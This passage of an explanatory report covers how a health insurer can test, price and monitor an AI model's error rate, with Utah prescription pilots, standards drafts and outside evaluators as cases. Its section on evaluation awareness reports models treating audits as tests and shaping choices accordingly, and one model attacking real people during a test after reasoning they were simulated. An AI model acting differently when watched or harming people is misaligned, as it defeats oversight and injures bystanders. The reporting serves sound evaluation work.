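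Concentrating the questions further where errors are suspected helps find errors but can weaken the proof that they are rare. Suppose a tenth of coverage questions concern treatments that need approval in advance, and the insurer suspects that most errors are there. If it chooses its 898 questions at random, about 90 will be about approval. Suppose it instead asks 300 about approval and 598 about everything else. If the assistant's error rate is at the limit and all its errors concern approval, the chance of finding none falls from about 5% to less than 1 in 10,000.

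But if the errors are elsewhere, 598 clean answers are too few. They rule out only error rates above 1 in 200 for those questions, so the whole test supports a limit of about 1 in 220 coverage questions instead of 1 in 300. The insurer can get both advantages by keeping the 808 questions about everything else and raising the number about approval from 90 to 300, for a total of 1,108.

Testers can also search for prompts that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues warn that this search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others because it covers the wrong prompts. The failures it finds are worth fixing, but counting them doesn't measure the error rate.

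### What the testing costs

The insurer pays for running the assistant and for the people who prepare and grade the questions. Suppose two clerks at $45 an hour each spend ten minutes writing a reference answer, which comes to $15 per question. Grading an answer takes one minute, or $0.75. One answer in twenty goes to a benefits specialist at $150 an hour for ten minutes, which adds $1.25 on average. These wages are invented. For running costs, Ndzomga gives a median of $0.44 for each of τ-bench's airline tasks, which brings the total to $17.44 per question.

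| Limit on serious errors and type of test | Questions | Running the assistant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, coverage questions only, no errors | 898 | $400 | $15,700 |
| 1 in 1,000, all questions, no errors | 2,995 | $1,300 | $52,200 |
| 1 in 1,000, all questions, up to 4 errors | 10,000 | $4,400 | $174,400 |
| 1 in 10,000, coverage questions only, no errors | 8,986 | $4,000 | $156,700 |
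| 1 in 10,000, all questions, no errors | 29,956 | $13,200 | $522,400 |

Running the assistant accounts for less than 3% of the total. As a check on that figure, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $5,500, still only a tenth of what the insurer pays its staff. Agents that work for a long time on expensive models can cost far more. Ndzomga's figures for software repair range from $0.08 to $32 per task, and at $32 the 2,995 runs would cost nearly $96,000. These are 2025 prices, so the insurer should get current ones.

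Testers should also run a small pilot before paying for the full test. Kapoor and colleagues found a serious fault in one of their customer-service agents only after spending a significant sum on running it, and they had to discard the results.

Repeating a question costs $2.44, about a seventh of the price of a new one, because the reference answer already exists. Repeats are good value only if the assistant's errors vary between runs. Testing a new version of the assistant on the same 2,995 questions costs about $7,300, provided the plans have not changed and the engineers have not seen the questions.

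A test is worth buying if it prevents the insurer from losing more than the test costs. At $2,000 per error, an assistant that makes a serious error in 1 of 500 answers would cost the insurer $80,000 a month, which is $40,000 more than the limit allows. Keeping that assistant out of use would save enough to cover the $52,200 test in about six weeks.

The larger test that allows up to four errors is harder to justify. It costs $122,000 more and raises the chance of passing by 22 percentage points for an assistant whose error rate is half the limit. If the assistant fails, clerks have to answer the questions at $100,000 a month, so the larger test is worth the extra money only if a failure would delay the launch by nearly six months. For an assistant that errs once in 5,000 answers, a delay of about three months would be enough.

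Checking a limit of 1 in 10,000 costs $156,700, even with coverage questions alone. Clerks could answer all 6,000 coverage questions for $30,000 a month, so the test costs about as much as five months of their work. If the supplier changes the model or the insurer changes its plans more often than every five months, the insurer would do better to leave those questions to the clerks.

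## Checking whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the health insurer's assistant answers 2,995 test questions without a serious error and goes into use. That result applies to one version of the assistant and one sample of questions. Members may ask about topics the test didn't cover, the supplier may update the model, the search software may fetch a different document, or a member may misunderstand a correct answer. These problems show up in different ways, so the insurer needs a separate check for each.

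### Different questions

The insurer drew its test questions from past records, but members' questions change with the season, and many members start a new plan each January. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in 1 of 400 coverage answers. In a month when 6,000 of its 20,000 questions are about coverage, it makes about 15 serious errors, which is within the limit of 20. If 9,000 of January's questions are about coverage, it makes about 23 and exceeds the limit, even though its error rate on coverage questions has not changed.

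The insurer can detect such a shift without grading any answers. By sorting 500 randomly chosen questions by topic, it can estimate the share about coverage to within about four percentage points. If the share has changed, the insurer can recalculate the overall error rate from the error rates for each topic. A subject missing from the test, such as a newly approved drug, needs new test questions.

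The people who use an assistant may also differ from those whose questions went into the test. Since December 2025, Utah has run a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system handles prescription renewal requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives an "unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence. Patients who choose the service may be healthier than average, or they may lack a regular doctor. The insurer can at least compare the ages and plans of members who use the assistant with those of members who phone.

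### Updates to the model and its instructions

An update can change which questions a model gets wrong, and how consistently, while barely changing its score. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was only one percentage point more accurate on single runs than GPT-6 Astra, but its remaining errors were far more likely to recur. An insurer that caught errors by asking the older model twice would catch far fewer of them this way after the update.

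If answers change while the questions and plans stay the same, that is a sign of an update. The insurer can check for this by running the same 100 questions every night and having software compare the verdicts, "covered" or "not covered", with those of the night before. At $0.44 per question, this costs $44 a night. If an update changes 5% of verdicts, the chance that at least one of the 100 changes is over 99%.

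Some verdicts will change even if the model hasn't, because answers vary between runs, so the insurer first needs a few weeks of normal results to see how many usually change. If one or two usually change and eight do one night, the insurer should ask the supplier what happened. Even if the new verdicts are better, the earlier pass no longer applies. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates makes unexpected changes rarer. The insurer's own engineers probably change the standing instructions more often than the supplier changes the model, so they need to log their changes too.

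### Changes in connected tools

If the insurer reorganises its files, the search software may start to fetch last year's plan, even though the model hasn't changed since it passed the test. The errors will cluster on one plan or start on one date. Software can record which document the assistant used for each answer and compare the document's plan number and year with the member's. It can check all 20,000 answers a month this way, whereas clerks can grade only a fraction.

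A tool can also work as designed and still lack important information. Doctronic's system looks up Surescripts, a record of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, this record doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure or notes from a recent hospital stay. A doctor may have stopped a drug at the last visit while the old prescription still looks active in the record. If the system then renews the drug, a grader who sees only the same record can't detect the mistake.

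The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or take a free video appointment, without requiring either. It argued that many human prescribers also work without the full record, and that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests. But it acknowledged that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what most of these renewals are for. The insurer has a similar problem if a plan pays for one scan a year and the assistant has no access to the claim showing that the member has already had one. Its auditors should therefore check the member's claims as well as the plan.

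### A trial of medical advice with 1,298 people

A good model can also fail because the user leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario without knowing the intended answers.

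The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

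| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition than people with one, and they chose the right course of action about as often.

In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 of the participants' opening messages gave only part of the necessary information, and participants added more later in only 7 of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73%. They suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants often left the correct one out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. Of two people who described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got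 advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually passed when given multiple-choice medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. These differences are a reason to be careful with benchmarks that use simulated customers, such as τ-bench.

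The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current products. Newer models would probably do better alone, and one that asks good follow-up questions might recover some of what users leave out, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher scores will help real users. The participants were also not ill. They had the relevant facts in a written description of the symptoms, but they lacked the fear that might make a patient more careful or more confused. Despite these limits, it is still right to compare a model alone with people using it.

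The health insurer could run a small version with 200 members. Each would get an invented situation, talk to the assistant, and then say whether the plan will pay and what they must do first. If 20 of them misunderstand a correct answer, the misunderstanding rate is 10%, with an error bar from about 6% to 14%. At that rate, about 600 of the 6,000 members who ask about coverage each month would misunderstand their plan. None of these cases would count toward the insurer's limit of 20 serious errors, which covers only wrong answers. Clearer wording, such as putting "get approval first" before "yes", might help more than a better model.

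### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The model may notice, for instance, that the questions are tidier than real ones or that the people and files in a scenario look invented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

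A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed or by how much, and without one it's hard to know how far to discount a good result.

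Evaluation awareness matters most for deliberate behaviour. If a model follows a rule only when it suspects a test, a pass is very weak evidence that it will follow the rule in use. A model can also behave badly when it suspects a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real.

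An honest mistake is different because the model doesn't choose to make it. If the assistant misreads the clause about prior approval, recognising a test won't by itself help it read the clause correctly. Awareness could still have an indirect effect if the model reasons longer or answers "I don't know" more often when it suspects a test. Kalai and colleagues found that models generally abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, which makes an indirect effect plausible, but they did not study how models behave when they suspect a test. The evidence that evaluation awareness hides honest mistakes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it complicates tests of deliberate behaviour.

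The insurer can look for such an effect by comparing how often the assistant abstains in the test and in real use. Abstentions are common enough for this comparison, but serious errors are too rare. If the assistant declined to answer 10% of the 2,995 test questions and only 6% of 500 real ones, the difference is probably not due to chance. The real questions may be easier, so the insurer should then send some of the test questions through the live system, worded as members would word them, and check whether the difference remains.

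Companies that use agents often have a second model watch what the agent does and read its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. This matters less for the insurer, because a clerk can check an answer about coverage against the plan without knowing how the model reached it.

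### Releasing the assistant in stages

Staged release gives an assistant more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. The health insurer could proceed as follows:

1. *Trial without effect.* The assistant drafts an answer to every real question, but clerks reply to the members without seeing the draft. Graders compare the two afterwards.
2. *Full review.* A clerk approves or corrects each of the assistant's answers before the member sees it.
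3. *Review after the fact.* The assistant replies at once. A clerk reads every answer within a day and phones the member if it is wrong.
4. *Sampling.* Clerks read a random sample of the answers.

At 20,000 questions a month, the trial without effect produces 3,000 drafts in less than five days. The insurer should run it for longer, because an ordinary week doesn't include the questions about new plans that come in January. The trial also can't show how members react to the answers, because members never see them.

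Full review protects members only if the clerks keep paying attention. After a few hundred correct answers, a clerk may start to approve answers out of habit. The insurer can measure this by inserting answers with known errors and counting how many the clerks catch, as long as the software stops these answers from reaching members. Reviewing answers after they reach members is suitable when someone can still undo a mistake. A clerk can phone a member whose operation is next month, but cannot help one who has already gone home from the emergency room because of a false "not covered" answer.

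The stopping rule applies at every stage, and the insurer should write it down before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain an error away. The rule should specify how many errors of what severity will stop the assistant, who can switch it off, and who will answer members' questions instead. If the insurer has dismissed its clerks, stopping the assistant will leave members with no one to ask.

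### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah began a second medical pilot in October 2026, in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health, and the system chooses among topical treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for patients 101 to 500 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would end it near the 600th.

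The Doctronic pilot has longer stages. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The zero-failure rule gives the most that each number of cases could show if the physicians found no errors at all:

| Cases without an error | Error rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
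|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (1 in 34) or more | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 84) or more | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% (1 in 167) or more | under 1% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% (1 in 418) or more | under 0.01% | 29% |

So even after 100 acne prescriptions without an error, the true error rate could still be 1 in 40. That may be tolerable for creams and gels, but not for blood thinners. After 500 cases without an error, the physicians could be fairly sure that errors are rarer than 1 in 167, but they would have little idea whether the rate is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. These figures hold only if later patients resemble the earlier ones and the physicians notice every error.

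Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those had been a random sample of real patients and all correct, they would rule out error rates above about 1 in 3,300, and another 100 cases would add almost nothing. The first 100 patients are still useful because they take their own photographs in their own bathrooms, describe their own medical history, and may not follow the instructions. Physician approval also protects those patients.

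Doctronic's early results show why "error-free" needs a definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At launch, the company had reported a 99.2% match with clinicians (Fortune, 2026), though it may have measured this differently. With 91% agreement, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 1 in 10,000, so a rule that allowed no disagreements would have stopped the pilot almost immediately.

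A disagreement does not always mean the system was wrong, however. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, and that it generally erred on the side of caution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, reports that the worst disagreements were rated "minor-to-moderate risk" and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. The state has since started an independent evaluation. A sensible rule would count only disagreements above a stated level of risk and have an outside physician rate them.

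Utah's medical board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. That is a fair answer while full review lasts, but the department can't give it once the system acts alone. The two sides could settle such a dispute more easily if they had agreed beforehand on which results would end the pilot.

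Partway through, in May 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of medicines that the system may renew. It also wanted the system to ask patients on certain blood thinners about unusual bleeding, symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, newly started drugs that interact with the blood thinner (such as aspirin), and recent or planned invasive procedures. If a patient answered "yes" to any of these, the system would refer the request to a physician. Such changes probably make the system safer, but they also make it a different system, so the count of error-free renewals for the affected drugs should start again. The office's 2026 agreement with Nolla makes changes easier to track, because all parties must sign any amendment to the company's plan and safety protocol.

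### A monthly audit of 500 answers

Once the health insurer's assistant reaches the sampling stage, suppose clerks audit 500 answers a month. Real questions come without reference answers, so each costs about $17 to check, or $8,500 a month. If the clerks choose from all 20,000 answers, a month without a serious error rules out only rates above 1 in 167. That is about 120 serious errors a month, six times the limit. The insurer learns much more for the same money if the clerks choose only from the 6,000 coverage answers, where nearly all serious errors occur:

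| Serious errors a month | At least one in 500 answers of any kind | At least one in 500 coverage answers | Four or more in 500 coverage answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 57% | 1% |
| 20 (the limit) | 39% | 81% | 9% |
| 40 | 63% | 96% | 43% |
| 100 | 92% | over 99% | 97% |

Stopping the assistant after a single error would be too strict, since an assistant making half the permitted errors would fail in 57% of months. A threshold of four errors is better because it almost always catches an assistant making five times the permitted errors and rarely stops a good one. However, an assistant making twice the permitted errors has a 57% chance of going undetected in any one month and about a 19% chance of going undetected three months in a row.

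Errors below the threshold still need investigation. Suppose the software fetches the wrong document for one small plan, so the assistant gets all 20 coverage questions that the plan's members ask each month wrong. The audit will probably include one or two of these answers, too few to stop the assistant. But a clerk who traces one to its cause can then search for every other answer about that plan.

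The clerks should also spread the audit over the month. Suppose an update makes 1 in 20 coverage answers wrong, or about ten a day. Clerks who check 17 coverage answers a day will typically find the fourth error after about five days, when around 50 members have received a wrong answer. If they do the whole audit at the end of the month, about 300 members will have received one by then.

The audit checks only one in twelve answers about coverage, so it will miss most errors that happen once or twice a month, however harmful. It will also miss cases where a member misunderstood a correct answer or left something out of their question. Software can find some of these cases by listing every claim the insurer refused after the assistant had answered "covered". This check includes all members, even those who misread the reply, but it finds only a false "yes", and only weeks later. A member who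 wrongly hears "no" may never make a claim or complain, so the insurer should also phone a few dozen members a month who got that answer and ask what they did next.

### When to repeat the full test

The insurer can decide in advance which changes need a full test with 898 coverage questions, the number that the zero-failure rule requires for its limit.

| Change or event | What the insurer should do |
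|---|---|
| New model version, standing instructions or search software | Full test before members use it |
| New plan year | Full test with new reference answers |
| Correction to one plan's document | Test that plan's questions and check which document the software fetches |
| New telephone number or office hours | Check the answers that mention them |
| Unusual number of changed verdicts in the nightly run | Ask the supplier for the cause, and run the full test if it changed the model or can't explain |
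| Four or more serious errors in a month's audit | Return coverage questions to clerks, repair the fault, then run the full test with fresh questions |

Changes to standing instructions belong in the first row even when they look harmless, because a new sentence about tone can make the assistant less likely to answer "I don't know". Engineers can avoid constant retesting by collecting small changes and releasing them together once a month.

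Results from audits that find no serious errors can be combined only while the system stays the same. Two months of coverage audits without a serious error provide 1,000 answers, slightly more than the original test, and the questions are more recent.

If the insurer can reuse the questions, repeating the full test costs about $2,200. Grading takes about 15 hours, so two clerks can finish in a day. If the supplier retires the old model at short notice, clerks can answer that day's 200 or so coverage questions for $1,000, half the average cost of one serious error.

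## Who sets the standard and who runs the test

The health insurer has so far chosen its own limit, written its own questions and had its own clerks grade the answers. It can learn a lot this way, but members can't tell it apart from a careless insurer that also advertises a "tested" assistant. A supplier that sells to 40 insurers may also face 40 different tests, with no insurer accepting another's results. An outside standard could prescribe a method of testing, a duty to report results, or a pass mark. By late 2026, official bodies had written several methods, a few reporting duties and almost no pass marks.

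### NIST's draft on benchmark testing

NIST, the US institute that ran the face recognition tests, released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, outside testers and companies that use AI. The draft covers benchmarks that software runs and grades. NIST says better methods are needed because many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

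*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations, which are familiar from the insurer's test. Testers should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should make the test resemble real use, report error bars, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. They should also think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time. Questions about coverage are checkable but less stable, because plans change every year.

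Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, the responsible NIST centre's news list still showed no final version. The draft is voluntary and offers a method and advice on reporting, but no pass mark.

Other governments have built on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, and warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever software can easily score. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester who follows every step still has to decide whether the score is good enough.

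### What the Princeton researchers found missing

Rabanser's group sent NIST a response to the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises its structure but objects that it concentrates on what models can do. NIST's own general framework for AI risk treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and the researchers wanted the draft to explain how to measure reliability. They named four main gaps:

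- *Repeated runs.* The draft treats the number of runs per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers would make repetition a basic requirement, because it shows whether a model always fails the same tasks.
- *Changed conditions.* The draft mentions that wording affects results. The researchers want testers to vary the wording, data formats and technical faults systematically.
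- *Confidence.* The draft doesn't ask testers to compare a model's stated confidence with its results.
- *Severity.* The draft describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The researchers want every report to show how serious the failures were, as well as the average score.

They also want testers to release full records of what an agent did. In such records from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The accuracy scores alone would not have shown this.

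The request about severity is most useful to the insurer, whose limit applies only to serious errors. Requiring a fixed number of repeats is harder to justify, because new questions give stronger evidence about rare errors than extra runs of old ones. A standard could require repeats on part of the test and new questions on the rest.

### ISO/IEC standards and customised tests

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have long published standards for testing ordinary software. Their ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, explains how to apply those standards to AI systems. It describes how to plan, run and document tests, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The standard doesn't set a limit on errors, so a supplier could document its tests perfectly and still sell an error-prone assistant.

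NIST has tried to speed up this work with "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. In 2025, it published an outline for a zero draft on testing AI, intended to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft called AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that an organisation can use to build an assessment for its own purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". A customised test suits an insurer's work better than a general one, but a buyer can't compare two suppliers that passed different customised tests. Insurers could get both a suitable test and comparable results by agreeing on a shared set of questions and adding their own.

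### The accuracy duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. The Act therefore requires a pass mark but lets the supplier choose it.

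European standards are supposed to supply the method. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has listed such a standard, a supplier that follows it is presumed to meet the matching duty in the AI Act. The same standard has to cover hiring software, credit scoring and many other uses, so it is unlikely to set a single error rate.

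The standards bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they set a new target of late 2026. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Document | Legal force | Method | Reporting | Pass mark |
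|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Yes | Recommended | None |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Voluntary draft | Yes, for building one's own test | Depends on the test | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Voluntary | Yes | Test records | None |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Left mainly to European standards | Supplier must declare accuracy | Supplier must set one |

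The Act would probably not apply to the insurer's assistant even if the insurer operated in Europe. It lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but the assistant only explains an existing plan. The large model behind the assistant may come under a separate EU code of practice, which addresses severe risks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, that code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The insurer would not learn from the code how often the assistant answers questions about a knee scan incorrectly.

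### Developers, buyers, outsiders and governments as testers

A standard also needs somebody to run the test, and each possible tester has a different weakness.

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal records and unreleased versions | Knows the model well, but often not the buyer's field | Gains from a good result | Developer |
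| Buyer | The finished product and its own customer records | Knows the customers and the rules, but may lack statistical skills | Independent of the seller, but may want the launch to go ahead | Each buyer separately |
| Independent body | From the public product to almost everything an employee sees | Knows testing, and sometimes the field | Depends on who pays and who can block publication | Donors, subscribers or the developer |
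| Government | Whatever a law or agreement provides | Strong on measurement | Has nothing to sell, but priorities can change with the government | Taxpayers |

Buyers are best placed to find errors like the insurer's, because they have the real questions and the plan documents. But if 40 insurers each pay $52,200 for much the same test, they spend about $2.1 million in total. A small insurer might skip the test and rely on the supplier's figures.

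Government testers also have to follow political priorities. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and had changed its name again by December 2026. Its newest draft is about how much "SI", or super intelligence, adds to what people can do, while the benchmark draft from January was still not final.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

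Legal research shows what an outside test can add to a seller's claims. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI tool, and Thomson Reuters told customers it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in its Westlaw database. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in spring 2024 and published the final results in 2025.

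The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and registered their study plan in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results later. Some questions asked for general research, some depended on a particular place or date, and some contained a false premise, such as a ruling that a judge never made. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

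LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the 202 questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% and gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The error bars for the hallucination rates are roughly 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

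Part of the dispute was about definitions. A citation can link to a real case, as LexisNexis promised, even if the case does not support the answer. A seller can therefore make a true but narrow claim that buyers understand as a much broader one. A standard definition would prevent this even without a pass mark.

The study also shows why testers need access to the products. Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers' requests to test the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company provided access after that version attracted public attention, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal products.

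These percentages describe products from 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of AI legal research tools, but it covered Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anyone with a subscription can test a legal research tool, but developers never release much of the important information about a new model. METR, whose analysis of software repairs was discussed earlier, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims twice in autumn 2026. The reviews concern catastrophic risks, not everyday mistakes, but they show how an outside reviewer's verdict can depend on evidence that the developer controls.

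*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

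For the November review, METR had much more information, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers.

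Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against evidence they can't see, and METR can only assess what Anthropic shows it. The right to disclose redactions partly helps, because it lets readers know how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust. An insurer could ask for the same right in any outside audit of its supplier.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto. The October review still followed the older terms because METR had agreed to it before the announcement.

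Money is the other threat to independence. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will be paying the firm that evaluates it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in favourable findings apart from the fee. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes similar doubts about the independence of the whole field, and about the state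 of its science.

### Public tests that need no permission

A tester who studies only the finished product gives up a lot of information but doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public benchmark this way. In an earlier trial, the charity found that chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and grade the answers on five points: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency over time and across wordings, and balance on matters of democratic importance. The charity promised a first report for mid-October 2026 and plans to publish the full results.

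Like the insurer's nightly run, the daily questions should help reveal unannounced updates. Full Fact will probably need to replace some of the questions regularly, since developers could train on whatever it publishes. The results should help people who use chatbots for news and public information, but they won't be much use for judging how chatbots handle questions about insurance plans.

A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish comparable results, as NIST did for face recognition. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, begun in July 2026, that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that process both pictures and text. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). An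 insurer can't use those results yet, but the approach would suit questions about standard insurance policies.

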